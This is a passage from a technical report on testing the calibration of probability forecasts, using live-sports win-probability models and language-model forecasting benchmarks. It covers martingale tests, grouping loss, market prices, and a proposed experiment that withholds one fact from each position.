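A forecast of 96.05% implies a 95% chance that the opponents are out of range, which matches the record. A forecast of 99% implies a 100% chance, which leaves out the possibility that they are in range. A forecast of 60% may look modest, but it implies only a 34% chance, which is much too low. The tester can also ask the model how likely it is that the opponents are out of range and check whether the answer is consistent with its forecast.

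None of the language-model experiments described so far used this check on event forecasts. It would take little compute, but it can't detect answers that are consistent and wrong. If a model gave the leaders an 80% chance of winning with the opponents in range, its forecasts could still satisfy the formula.

### Positions that the rules decide

In some positions, the rules leave only one possible result, so a tester knows the right forecast without any data. In the kneel-down example with 1:50 left, if the opponents have no timeouts, the leaders are certain to win apart from the tiny risk of a fumbled snap, so the random-walk formula's 98.0% is too low.

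The old nfl4th failed an even simpler version of this test. If a successful fourth-down play used up all the time left in the fourth quarter, the program valued the result as a first down from which the team could still kick a field goal, so it could give a team that had already lost a chance of winning. nflverse corrected this in 2026, and a position with no time left now counts as a win, a loss or a trip to overtime. The release notes for nflfastR, also from nflverse, describe a similar fix, which made the last entry for each finished game 0, 0.5, 1 or blank.

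For other positions, a tester can set a limit on the right answer but can't calculate it exactly. *Revamping Win Probability for 2025* describes a tied game in which a team has the ball on the 1-yard line with one second left. That team's chance of winning must be at least its chance of making a very short field goal. A forecast of 50% or less is clearly wrong, even if the tester doesn't know whether the right figure is 97% or 99%.

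Such tests suit language models because the tester can write positions that don't appear in any training text. A prompt could describe the 1:50 position once with no timeouts, once with three, and once without mentioning them. A forecast of 100% in the last case would mean that it relied on an assumed number of timeouts.

The tests don't apply to ordinary positions in the middle of a game, where the rules of the game don't determine the answer. They can also make a program look better than it is. Hand-written rules overrode nfl4th's old models in some late positions, so a tester who checked only those positions would have learned nothing about the models.

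### Following a forecast as it changes

A series of forecasts for the same event provides another test, based on the martingale property. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a comparison of two quantities:

Movement = sum of (next forecast − current forecast)²

Uncertainty reduction = p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁)

Here p₀ is the first forecast and p₁ is the last. For a single step from p to the next forecast, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2p − 1) × (p − next p). If the expected next forecast equals p, this difference is zero on average, so movement and uncertainty reduction should be equal on average over many events.

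They illustrate this with the chance of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the forecast falls to 0%, and total movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and total movement is 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

A ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction above 1 means that forecasts swing too much, and a ratio below 1 means that they swing too little. Augenblick and Rabin found a ratio of 1.20 for more than 3,000 volunteers who forecast world events. The ratio was 1.046 for live odds on the betting exchange Betfair, or 1.012 excluding very small trades. It was 0.931 for the baseball site FanGraphs' win probabilities in 11,753 games, a small but statistically clear shortfall. Augenblick and Rabin suggest several possible causes of this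 shortfall, including changes in how baseball teams play and game states that were too broad or too narrow, but didn't test them.

This test is poor at detecting missing variables. The blind model gives a forecast of 96.05%, which moves to 100% or 0% once the result is known. The expected movement is 0.0379, equal to the initial uncertainty, so the model passes. Augenblick and Rabin make the same point about any algorithm that consistently ignores a fact.

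A forecaster can fail, however, if it stops using a fact it used earlier. Suppose teams that go 2–0 up always win, while teams leading 2–1 win 75% of the time overall. If a model uses only the current score, its estimate for the leading team will drop from 100% to 75% when the score goes from 2–0 to 2–1, even though that team is still certain to win. A language model might make this error if software removed an early part of a long conversation.

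The test can also catch overconfidence. The forecaster that always says 99% has an expected movement of 0.0388 and an uncertainty reduction of only 0.0099, a ratio of 3.9. But all the movement comes from the final step to the actual result, so an ordinary calibration check would find the same problem. In simulations with 100 series of forecasts, the test detected mild overreaction to evidence 62% of the time. It detected a wrong starting probability of 60% instead of 50% only 6% of the time, little more than its false-alarm rate of 5%.

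### What martingale tests find in language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied a similar test to language models' reasoning. A second model read each piece of reasoning and estimated the probability it expressed at each stage. The researchers then fitted a line to the changes:

Change in probability = β₀ + β₁ × earlier probability

The score, β₁, should be zero. A positive score means the model tends to become more convinced of whatever it already favoured. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4.

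On forecasting questions, the average score was 0.037. At that score, a model's next change in its estimate is on average about 1.5 percentage points higher when it starts at 90% than when it starts at 50%. This difference is small, but it can build up over many steps. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

Higher entrenchment scores on forecasting questions went with worse Brier scores. At an entrenchment score of about 0.04, the models did worse than always guessing 50%. This is a correlation across models and prompts, so it doesn't establish that entrenchment made the forecasts worse. He et al. gave the models no new evidence between stages, so the test measured how they reasoned, not how they would respond to learning a missing fact.

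Akke and colleagues did give the models new evidence and found the opposite problem. Across 13,484 pieces of reasoning, the models overreacted to new experimental results, especially the first batch, with or without the chemical names and properties. Both findings can be right, since a model may become more confident in its first view when it reasons without new evidence and overreact when it receives some.

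Akke and colleagues also found that random errors in reading a forecaster's probability can look like overreaction in the usual calculations. Suppose the forecaster's probability is always 50%, but the model that reads its reasoning records 40% or 60% at random. The next reading averages 50%, so the forecaster appears to move down ten points after a reading of 60% and up ten points after a reading of 40%. The score is then −1, which looks like extreme overreaction even though the probability never changed. If He and colleagues' readings had random errors like these, their positive scores were probably too low, which would strengthen their finding of entrenchment.

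Noise is also a practical problem in live sport. If a language model's stated win probability varies randomly with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the noise adds about 0.005 to the movement at each update. Over 50 updates it adds 0.25, which equals the real movement expected in an even game, so the ratio doubles to about 2. Asking the model ten times at each update and averaging the answers would cut the excess movement to about 10%.

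Other researchers use the model's own output in place of new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) requires that a model's probabilities not drift in a predictable direction as its answers to the same question accumulate. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes an earlier test by Falck and colleagues that compares a model's predictions at different future steps. They found that language models can fail it. These tests need no outside data, but a model that repeats the same wrong answer every time would pass them.

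### Comparing two forecasters

If a better-informed forecaster is available, a tester can compare the two without knowing which facts account for the difference. As in Roth and colleagues' procedure, the tester checks both against the results in cases where they disagree by a lot. If the informed forecaster averages correctly over everything both of them know, then:

Average of (blind forecast − informed forecast)² = blind Brier score − informed Brier score

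In the example, both sides equal 0.0165, so the tester can estimate the grouping loss from the forecasts alone. The tester can also use the large disagreements to find the 500 games with the opponents in range, which may make the missing fact easy to guess.

nflfastR's two models already form such a pair, and they differ mainly in the point spread. nfl4th had a pair too, but averaged them into one number. If anyone had listed the plays on which the two models disagreed most, those late in close games might have included many in which the away team had used its timeouts.

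Two forecasters can also disagree because one is badly fitted, as may have happened when Inpredictable and ESPN gave Houston such different chances of winning with a three-point lead. Forecasters that agree closely may still both be missing the same fact. Betting odds are often the best-informed forecast available in sport.

### Finding slices that nobody has labelled

All these methods are easier to apply with a list of variables the model might be missing. Researchers in medical imaging call it "hidden stratification" when a model does badly on a group that nobody has labelled. A well-known example is a program that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many patients in its data have already been treated with a chest drain, so the program can do well by recognizing drains and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

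Perez-Lebel and colleagues developed a way to search for such groups automatically. They take the cases that received similar forecasts and use half of them to grow a decision tree, which splits the cases into regions with different success rates. They then measure those rates on the other half. If a forecast of 70% covers two equally large regions with rates of 60% and 80%, the grouping loss is at least 0.01. The loss could be higher because each region may contain a mixture that the tree didn't separate.

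Observed rates in small regions also differ by chance. If the true rate is 70% everywhere and each region has 12 cases, chance alone will produce an apparent grouping loss of about 0.0175, more than in the whole field-goal example. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract the variation expected by chance.

In tests on 30,000 unusual pictures, such as paintings, toys and origami, most of 15 image classifiers had substantial grouping loss. On ordinary photographs like those used in training, they had little or none. A language model that classified questions by topic had the same pattern, with grouping loss on five new topics but no sign of it on five familiar ones. A developer who looks for hidden groups only in data that resemble the training set may therefore find nothing.

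The method doesn't label the groups it finds, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues had to look at the pictures in each one. They concluded that the groups seemed to reflect how realistic an image was or what kind of artwork it showed.

Chen and colleagues used the same kind of tree on language models and recalibrated each group separately, which improved the Brier score and the grouping loss. But their results suggest that the search can miss a lot. On the birth-date questions, the estimated grouping loss was only 0.0021 out of a Brier score of 0.1143, even though splitting people by nationality had revealed very large errors. Either the affected groups were too small to change the average much, or the tree didn't separate them well.

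Poorly calibrated overall confidence was sometimes a bigger problem than hidden groups. When Chen and colleagues prompted Mistral-7B to state its confidence in these answers, its calibration loss was 1.39 and its grouping loss was 0.004. When overall confidence is that far off, a developer should correct it before looking for hidden groups.

These searches can find only differences that the model registered in some form, because both groups of researchers grew their trees from the model's internal representation of each case. If a win-probability model never receives the opponents' position, its internal representation is the same whether they are in range or not, so no tree grown from it can separate the two cases. The method can find a fact that the model received but didn't use properly, but to find a missing variable, the analyst has to grow the tree from other records.

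### Which test for which cause?

The best test depends on how the error arises, and most causes have at least one common test that would miss them.

| How the error arises | Test most likely to catch it | What it needs | Test likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing, but the model averages over it correctly | Splitting results by that fact, or comparing with an informed forecaster | Results, plus a record of the fact or the other forecasts | Overall calibration; martingale tests |
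| The model receives a fact but doesn't use it | Changing the fact; positions that the rules decide | A rough idea of the fact's effect | Overall calibration |
| The model assumes the likeliest value | Removing the fact and checking that the forecast is a sensible average | Forecasts with and without the fact | Changing a fact that the prompt states |
| The hidden case becomes more common | Calibration by season or date | Recent results | Any score on old data |
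| The hidden fact determines when people consult the model | Calibration on the cases in which people used it | A log of use | Calibration over all cases |
| People act on the forecast | Giving forecasts to randomly chosen users and comparing outcomes | Control over who sees them | Calibration on data from before its use |
| The model has the right facts but combines them badly | A more flexible model with the same inputs; very small changes to one input | New games for the comparison | Checks of direction alone |

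## Are live sports a good place to test calibration?

Live sports are good for testing what a model does when one known fact is missing. They are much less useful for testing how a model handles facts that nobody thought to list, which matter more in medicine and policy. Researchers ran several sports benchmarks for language models in 2025 and 2026, but nearly all of them collected forecasts before play began, when few forecasts are close to 0% or 100%.

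### What sport offers a tester

Live sports produce results quickly, and people rarely dispute them. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) matched betting prices to the logs of 1,438 NBA games, half of which were over within 139 minutes. A question about the winner only has to specify whether extra time counts.

The logs are also unusually complete. The NBA's log gives a time for every score, foul, turnover, timeout and substitution, so a tester who deletes one entry knows exactly what the model didn't receive. Patient records are harder to use this way, because a blank may mean nobody ordered the test or nobody wrote down the result.

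No model can have memorized the result of a game that hasn't happened yet. With old games, a model may recognize the game even without team names. If a prompt describes a 28–3 lead in the third quarter, the model might rate the leaders' chances low because it recalls Atlanta's Super Bowl defeat. Tests on logged games should therefore use games played after the model's training text ends, with search tools turned off.

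Almost every professional game also has betting odds, which provide a second forecast for comparison. But a model that finds the odds can copy them.

### LLM-SoccerArena

The most carefully designed benchmark so far is the work of Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*. Seven language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 soccer World Cup. Each model forecast every match under 12 conditions:

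- at the start of the tournament stage, 24 hours before kickoff and two hours before kickoff;
- with and without web search;
- giving the likeliest score first, or the probabilities first.

This makes 104 × 7 × 12 = 8,736 match forecasts, all stored before the results were known. The prompts gave the teams, venue, stage and kickoff time but no odds, injuries or recent results. Each forecast divided 100% among a home win, a draw and an away win after 90 minutes. Schröder and colleagues scored the forecasts with a three-way Brier score, which adds the squared errors for the three outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. A forecast that gives each outcome one third scores 0.667.

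To check calibration, they averaged the seven models' forecasts from 24 hours before each match and sorted the averages into five bins for each outcome. The calibration curves broadly followed the ideal line, with wide margins of error. For example, the average forecast probability of a draw was 24.7%, and 27.9% of matches were drawn. The 95% interval for this difference ranges from forecasts being 12.5 points too low to 4.9 points too high, so the test could have missed a large error.

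Averaging also makes the result less informative about any one model. If one model gives a team 90% and another gives it 70%, the check uses only the 80% average, and the averages may be well calibrated even when the 90% forecasts are not. The seven models did mostly agree, with an average correlation of 0.943 between their probabilities, so together they provide little more evidence than one model and can all be wrong at the same time.

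Each model answered the 15 tournament questions in four versions before the first match. The 28 sets of answers named the right group winner 91% of the time, but all 28 chose Portugal to win Group K, which Colombia won. For one question, the models estimated every team's chance of reaching the semifinals. Four teams reach the semifinals, so these chances must add up to four, but in several sets they didn't. A tester can check this sum without waiting for results.

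Web search improved the average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512 at 24 hours before kickoff, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.040 for the gain. Turning search off is a crude missing-variable test because it hides all recent news at once. The score also doesn't show whether the models became suitably less sure without the news or just more often wrong. Waiting until two hours before kickoff, when more team news is available, improved the score with search by only 0.002.

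Schröder and colleagues also compared the two-hour forecasts with bookmakers' final odds, after removing the bookmakers' profit margin. Gemini scored 0.497 and the odds 0.498, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other six models scored between 0.500 and 0.529. These scores are impressive for general-purpose models, but the models had web access and may have owed some of their skill to bookmakers' odds. The share of explanations that mentioned odds or betting markets was 60 percentage points higher with search on than with it off.

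### Other benchmarks, and the one that forecast during play

Copying is even easier in Prophet Arena, which Yang, Mahns and colleagues built from 1,367 events on Kalshi, a US exchange, and described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025). Sports made up 76% of the events. Kalshi's contracts pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a chance of about 80%. GPT-5 had a lower calibration error than the market (0.042 against 0.069) and a slightly better Brier score (0.184 against 0.187).

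However, the prompts included the market prices. In a separate test on 100 events, the models did almost as well with prices alone as with prices and news, and worst with neither. GPT-5's low calibration error may therefore show mainly that it used the prices sensibly and made slightly more cautious forecasts than the market. Yang and colleagues also left out all forecasts made within three hours of an event's resolution, when the market was more accurate than the models. For sports, this removed nearly all forecasts made during play.

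Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 Kalshi questions, 83 of them about sport, without showing them prices. All five were overconfident, but GPT-5.2's calibration error of 0.395, the worst of the five, is doubtful. GPT-5.2 gave only one event a chance below 50%, yet 60% of the events didn't happen and 65% of its yes-or-no answers were right. It must therefore often have answered "no" about events it had given a chance of 50% or more.

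GPT-5.2 was prompted for its confidence that the answer was "yes", but it probably gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. Nel's separate count of errors seems to avoid this problem. When GPT-5.2 reported more than 90% confidence, it was wrong 27.7% of the time. That is still serious overconfidence, but much less than the calibration error suggests.

Some benchmarks use sport to test an AI's decisions instead of its probability estimates. In *KellyBench* (2026), for example, AI agents receive bookmakers' odds and manage a betting budget through a simulated season of the Premier League, England's top soccer division.

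Of these benchmarks, only *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts during play. In its main part, 13 systems forecast World Cup matches a day ahead. Nine received the same package of news, statistics and, where available, odds, and the other four searched for information themselves. On shared matches, all three models tested both ways scored lower when they searched. This is consistent with the gain from search in LLM-SoccerArena, where models without search had no current information.

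In a smaller, exploratory part of the study, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview received the minute, score, events and available statistics about every seven minutes and updated their forecasts. When the score changed between two updates, the share of forecasts favouring the eventual result rose from 55–67% to 77–79%. The models therefore used the new score, which is a minimal requirement for a forecaster.

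From the 91st minute on, this share was 80% for Claude, 74% for Gemini and 68% for GPT-5.4. These minutes presumably include extra time in knockout matches, which starts with the score level. That may be why the shares look low, given that a team leading in stoppage time nearly always wins. Wang and colleagues report Brier scores but not how often their models' 95% or 99% forecasts failed, so their results don't show whether the models were overconfident late in matches.

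They did store the match state at every update. A researcher could give the same models the same states without mentioning red cards, which leave a team a player short for the rest of the match, and see how the forecasts change.

### How many games does a 99% forecast need?

Suppose a model says 99%, and the right figure is 97%. Let p₀ be the stated probability and p₁ the true one. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the error, the usual approximation for the number of independent games is:

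n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

The two square roots are 0.0995 and 0.1706, so n = (0.307/0.02)², or about 240. Losses come in whole numbers, so an exact calculation is more accurate, and it gives about 260. The tester flags the 99% estimate if there are six or more losses. The average number of losses should be 2.6 if 99% is right and 7.9 if 97% is right.

Whether a season is long enough depends on how the tester picks the forecasts. Almost every game provides a forecast of 99% or more if the tester takes the first one to reach that level, because the winner is usually all but certain just before the end, but hardly any game provides one at halftime. In the simulation in *The New York Knicks and the martingale property of calibrated probability forecasts*, halftime forecasts for evenly matched teams were spread uniformly from 0% to 100%. Only 2% of those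 games would have a team at 99% or above, so collecting 260 such forecasts would take 13,000 games, or more than ten NBA seasons.

Testing a slice also takes longer. The last column assumes that the suspected fact matters in 5% of games.

| Competition | Games | Seasons needed, one 99% forecast per game | Seasons needed for a 5% slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major League Baseball | 2,430 | 0.1 | 2 |
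| NHL (ice hockey), 2025–26 | 1,312 | 0.2 | 4 |
| NBA | 1,230 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Premier League | 380 | 0.7 | 14 |
| NFL | 272 | 1 | 19 |
| World Cup | 104 | 2.5 tournaments | 50 tournaments |

Baseball and basketball are therefore better places to test extreme forecasts than the NFL, and a World Cup is too small even in the best case. Tennis is another good source. *Forecasting the Winner of a Live Tennis Match* (Xie and Muppidi, 2026) used 8,222 Grand Slam matches with 1.5 million logged points, about 183 for each match result. A 5% slice would still contain over 400 matches.

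Only the number of matches counts when testing 99% forecasts, but the extra points or plays within each match help build a model. Brill and colleagues got much better estimates in their toy sport from all the plays of each game than from one random play per game.

Larger errors can be detected with far fewer games. In Nel's study, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 20 events a chance above 90%, averaging 94.6%, and only 14 of them happened. If the forecasts had been right and the events independent, the chance of six or more failures would have been less than one in a thousand.

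### Are market prices calibrated during play?

Prices from before a game are a good benchmark. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) reports that adjusting NBA prices on Polymarket, another exchange, to fit past results didn't improve their scores on 2,272 held-out observations, each for one team in one game. Angelini and De Angelis likewise found that Kalshi's last prices before NBA games were well calibrated.

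Researchers agree less about prices during play. *Integrity at Stake* (2026) calls research on in-play betting scarce and its findings on market efficiency mixed. Two newer studies of Kalshi found errors, but each has a weakness in its method.

In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) examined 23 million trades on NBA, NHL and baseball games and grouped them by the time left until trading closed at the end of the game. Between 30 minutes and four hours before the close, prices were well calibrated. In the last ten minutes they were much too close to 50%, especially in hockey, where teams priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi suggests that traders about to lose money overpaid for contracts on the other side as insurance, but accepts that the data can't rule out other causes.

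Grouping trades by how long before the close they occurred may explain part of the pattern, because nobody knows during a game exactly when it will end. For example, in 100 hockey games, a team might trail by a goal with a few minutes left while its contract costs 15 cents. If 70 of these teams lose without scoring again, and the other 30 tie the game and win half the time in overtime, the price was exactly right. But if overtime delays the close enough, the trades in those 30 games no longer fall in the last ten minutes. The remaining 70 games are all losses, so teams priced at 15% appear to have had no chance.

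This breaks Dawid's condition that a tester choose cases using only what was known at the time. Grouping trades by the game clock would avoid the problem. The number of trades is also misleading, since they come from a few weeks of play and probably fewer than 2,000 games.

Angelini and De Angelis compared minute-by-minute NBA prices with a win-probability model built from pregame prices and the state of the game. When the model's estimate moved by ten percentage points, the price moved by only about 6.4 in the same minute, then tended to make up the rest over the next several minutes. The shortfall was greatest in games with little trading, after striking events such as a three-point shot or a change of lead.

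Random errors in the model would also make prices seem to underreact. If the model jumps by ten points when the true chance has moved by six, a price that correctly moves by six will look like an underreaction. The later drift is better evidence of underreaction, because prices shouldn't keep moving towards a mistaken estimate. Traders couldn't easily profit from the drift because the gap between buying and selling prices was too wide.

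Prices that react slowly to news can still be calibrated on average. A team's price is a little too low after good news and a little too high after bad news, so the errors can cancel when an analyst pools all trades at 70 cents. The events of the last minute then act like a variable missing from the market's forecast.

A tester can therefore use in-play prices for comparison, but shouldn't treat them as the right answer. If a model and the market disagree just after a basket, the model's estimate may be more current than the price. The safest benchmarks are the pre-game price and, for forecasts made during play, the final results.

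### A test with one fact deleted

Live sports would be most useful for a controlled version of the experiments in which researchers removed part of a passage. None of the benchmarks above did this with forecasts made during play. An NFL test could withhold the number of timeouts the trailing team has left, since timeouts have a large effect late in a close game and that effect follows from the rules.

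1. Before looking at any results, the tester fixes a rule for choosing one position per game, such as the first snap in the last three minutes with a team ahead by eight points or fewer. All games must be later than the model's training text.
2. The tester saves each position and writes six versions of it. Four give the trailing team zero, one, two or three timeouts, and one of these is the true number. The fifth leaves the number out. The sixth keeps the true number but leaves out something irrelevant, such as the name of the stadium.
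3. The tester removes team names, odds and anything else that gives the number away, such as a list of earlier plays that mentions the timeouts. In-play odds are especially revealing, because the people who set them can see the scoreboard.
4. The model forecasts each version ten times, in separate conversations and without search. The tester averages the ten forecasts to reduce random variation.
5. The tester compares the forecast without the number with the average of the four forecasts that include it, weighted by how common each number is in past games with similar positions.
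6. After the games, the tester scores the forecasts with the true number separately for each number of timeouts, and those without the number over all games together.

With 260 games, this comes to 15,600 forecasts, less than twice as many as in LLM-SoccerArena. Invented figures for one position show how the comparison in step 5 works:

| Trailing team's timeouts | Share of similar past positions | Forecast for the leaders when the prompt gives this number |
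|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 99% |
| 1 | 30% | 97% |
| 2 | 20% | 90% |
| 3 | 10% | 82% |

The weighted average is 94.9%. If the model gives about 95% when the number of timeouts is missing, it is averaging properly. If it gives 99%, it is probably treating the opponents as having no timeouts, and the leaders will lose five times as often as it predicts. If it gives 70%, it has become too cautious. A tester can learn this from a few dozen positions without any game results. Detecting the error in the 99% forecast from results alone would take about 80 games in such positions.

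Game results are still necessary, because four bad forecasts could have the correct average. The two kinds of forecast in step 6 need different scoring. Forecasts made with the number of timeouts should be right within each slice, and if they aren't, the model is misusing that information. Without the number, even a perfect forecaster would give 94.9% when the opponents have three timeouts and the leaders' real chance is 82%. The error in that slice measures the effect of the missing information and shouldn't count against the model.

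To measure the uncertainty, the tester draws whole games at random with replacement, keeping all six versions of a position together, and recalculates every figure. The tester repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error. Treating the 15,600 forecasts as independent would make this margin far too narrow.

Researchers should run the same test on a win-probability model that uses timeouts, such as nflfastR's, and give it the true number of timeouts. If that model also does badly on a subset of the data, the cause may be an unusual season rather than the language model.

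### Would a good result carry over to medicine or policy?

A pass would show that a model can average over the possible values of a well-known variable, such as a football team's remaining timeouts (zero to three), when records show how common each value is. This would be useful to know because van Buuren's experiment suggests that models sometimes fill a gap with one value without mentioning it. But it would be weak evidence about medicine, where the model might first have to work out that something was missing, such as a recent change in medication that a doctor reading the case summary might not know about.

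Facts are also missing for different reasons in the test than in a hospital. The tester deletes the timeout count from every position, so its absence carries no information. A hospital may skip a scan because the patient looks well, and a model should take that into account. Treatment decisions can also change the outcome, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma. Coaches can act on forecasts too, but the tester can keep them from seeing the model's.

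Policy forecasts are also harder because there may be no similar past cases from which to take the weights. For a new trade law or a war, two sensible forecasters could average over the same missing fact and get very different answers. Sports change too, as when leagues revise their rules or when scoring rose sharply in the NFL's 2020 season, but these changes are small and soon show up in the next season's results.

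Failing a calibration test on live sports would be more informative than passing one. If a model assumes a value for something as well documented as timeouts, we have little reason to trust it to average over rarer unknowns. But it might do better in medicine if its developers had trained it on incomplete medical cases, as Li and colleagues did with their models.

There is little direct evidence on whether calibration carries over. Nel gives Brier scores by subject for Claude Opus 4.5, the best calibrated of the five models. The last column shows the score a forecaster would have got by giving every question in a subject the same probability, equal to the share of that subject's events that happened.

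| Subject | Questions | Events that happened | Claude's Brier score | Base-rate Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 83 | 34.9% | 0.193 | 0.227 |
| Entertainment | 47 | 36.2% | 0.187 | 0.231 |
| Elections | 24 | 20.8% | 0.172 | 0.165 |
| Whether someone will say a given word | 19 | 36.8% | 0.357 | 0.233 |
| Cryptocurrency | 11 | 27.3% | 0.240 | 0.198 |

Claude beat the base rate in sport and entertainment but not in the other three subjects. Its raw score was better for elections than for sport only because fewer of the election events happened, which made them easier to forecast. The base-rate forecaster has an unfair advantage because it uses rates that nobody knows beforehand, and the results for the smaller groups are weak evidence. Brier scores also depend on knowledge as well as calibration. Still, these results are a reason not to judge a model's election forecasts by its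 record in sport.

Yang and colleagues found that their main results held when they gave sport less weight, which is more encouraging. But their models had access to market prices in every subject, so the result may only mean that the models use prices equally well in all of them.

The markets' own calibration differs by subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices on political events were often too close to 50% on both Kalshi and Polymarket, and that calibration also varied with time left and trade size. An adjustment that corrected sports prices could make political prices worse.

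Training results suggest that calibration partly carries over from one subject to another. When Damani and colleagues added a Brier term to the reward for maths problems, calibration improved on other subjects too, though it remained much worse there than on maths. A similar experiment could train a model on games with deleted facts, then test it on medical cases with one finding removed, using cases with records of how often each finding occurs. Wang and colleagues don't assume their World Cup results apply even to other soccer competitions, and advise testing each new competition separately.
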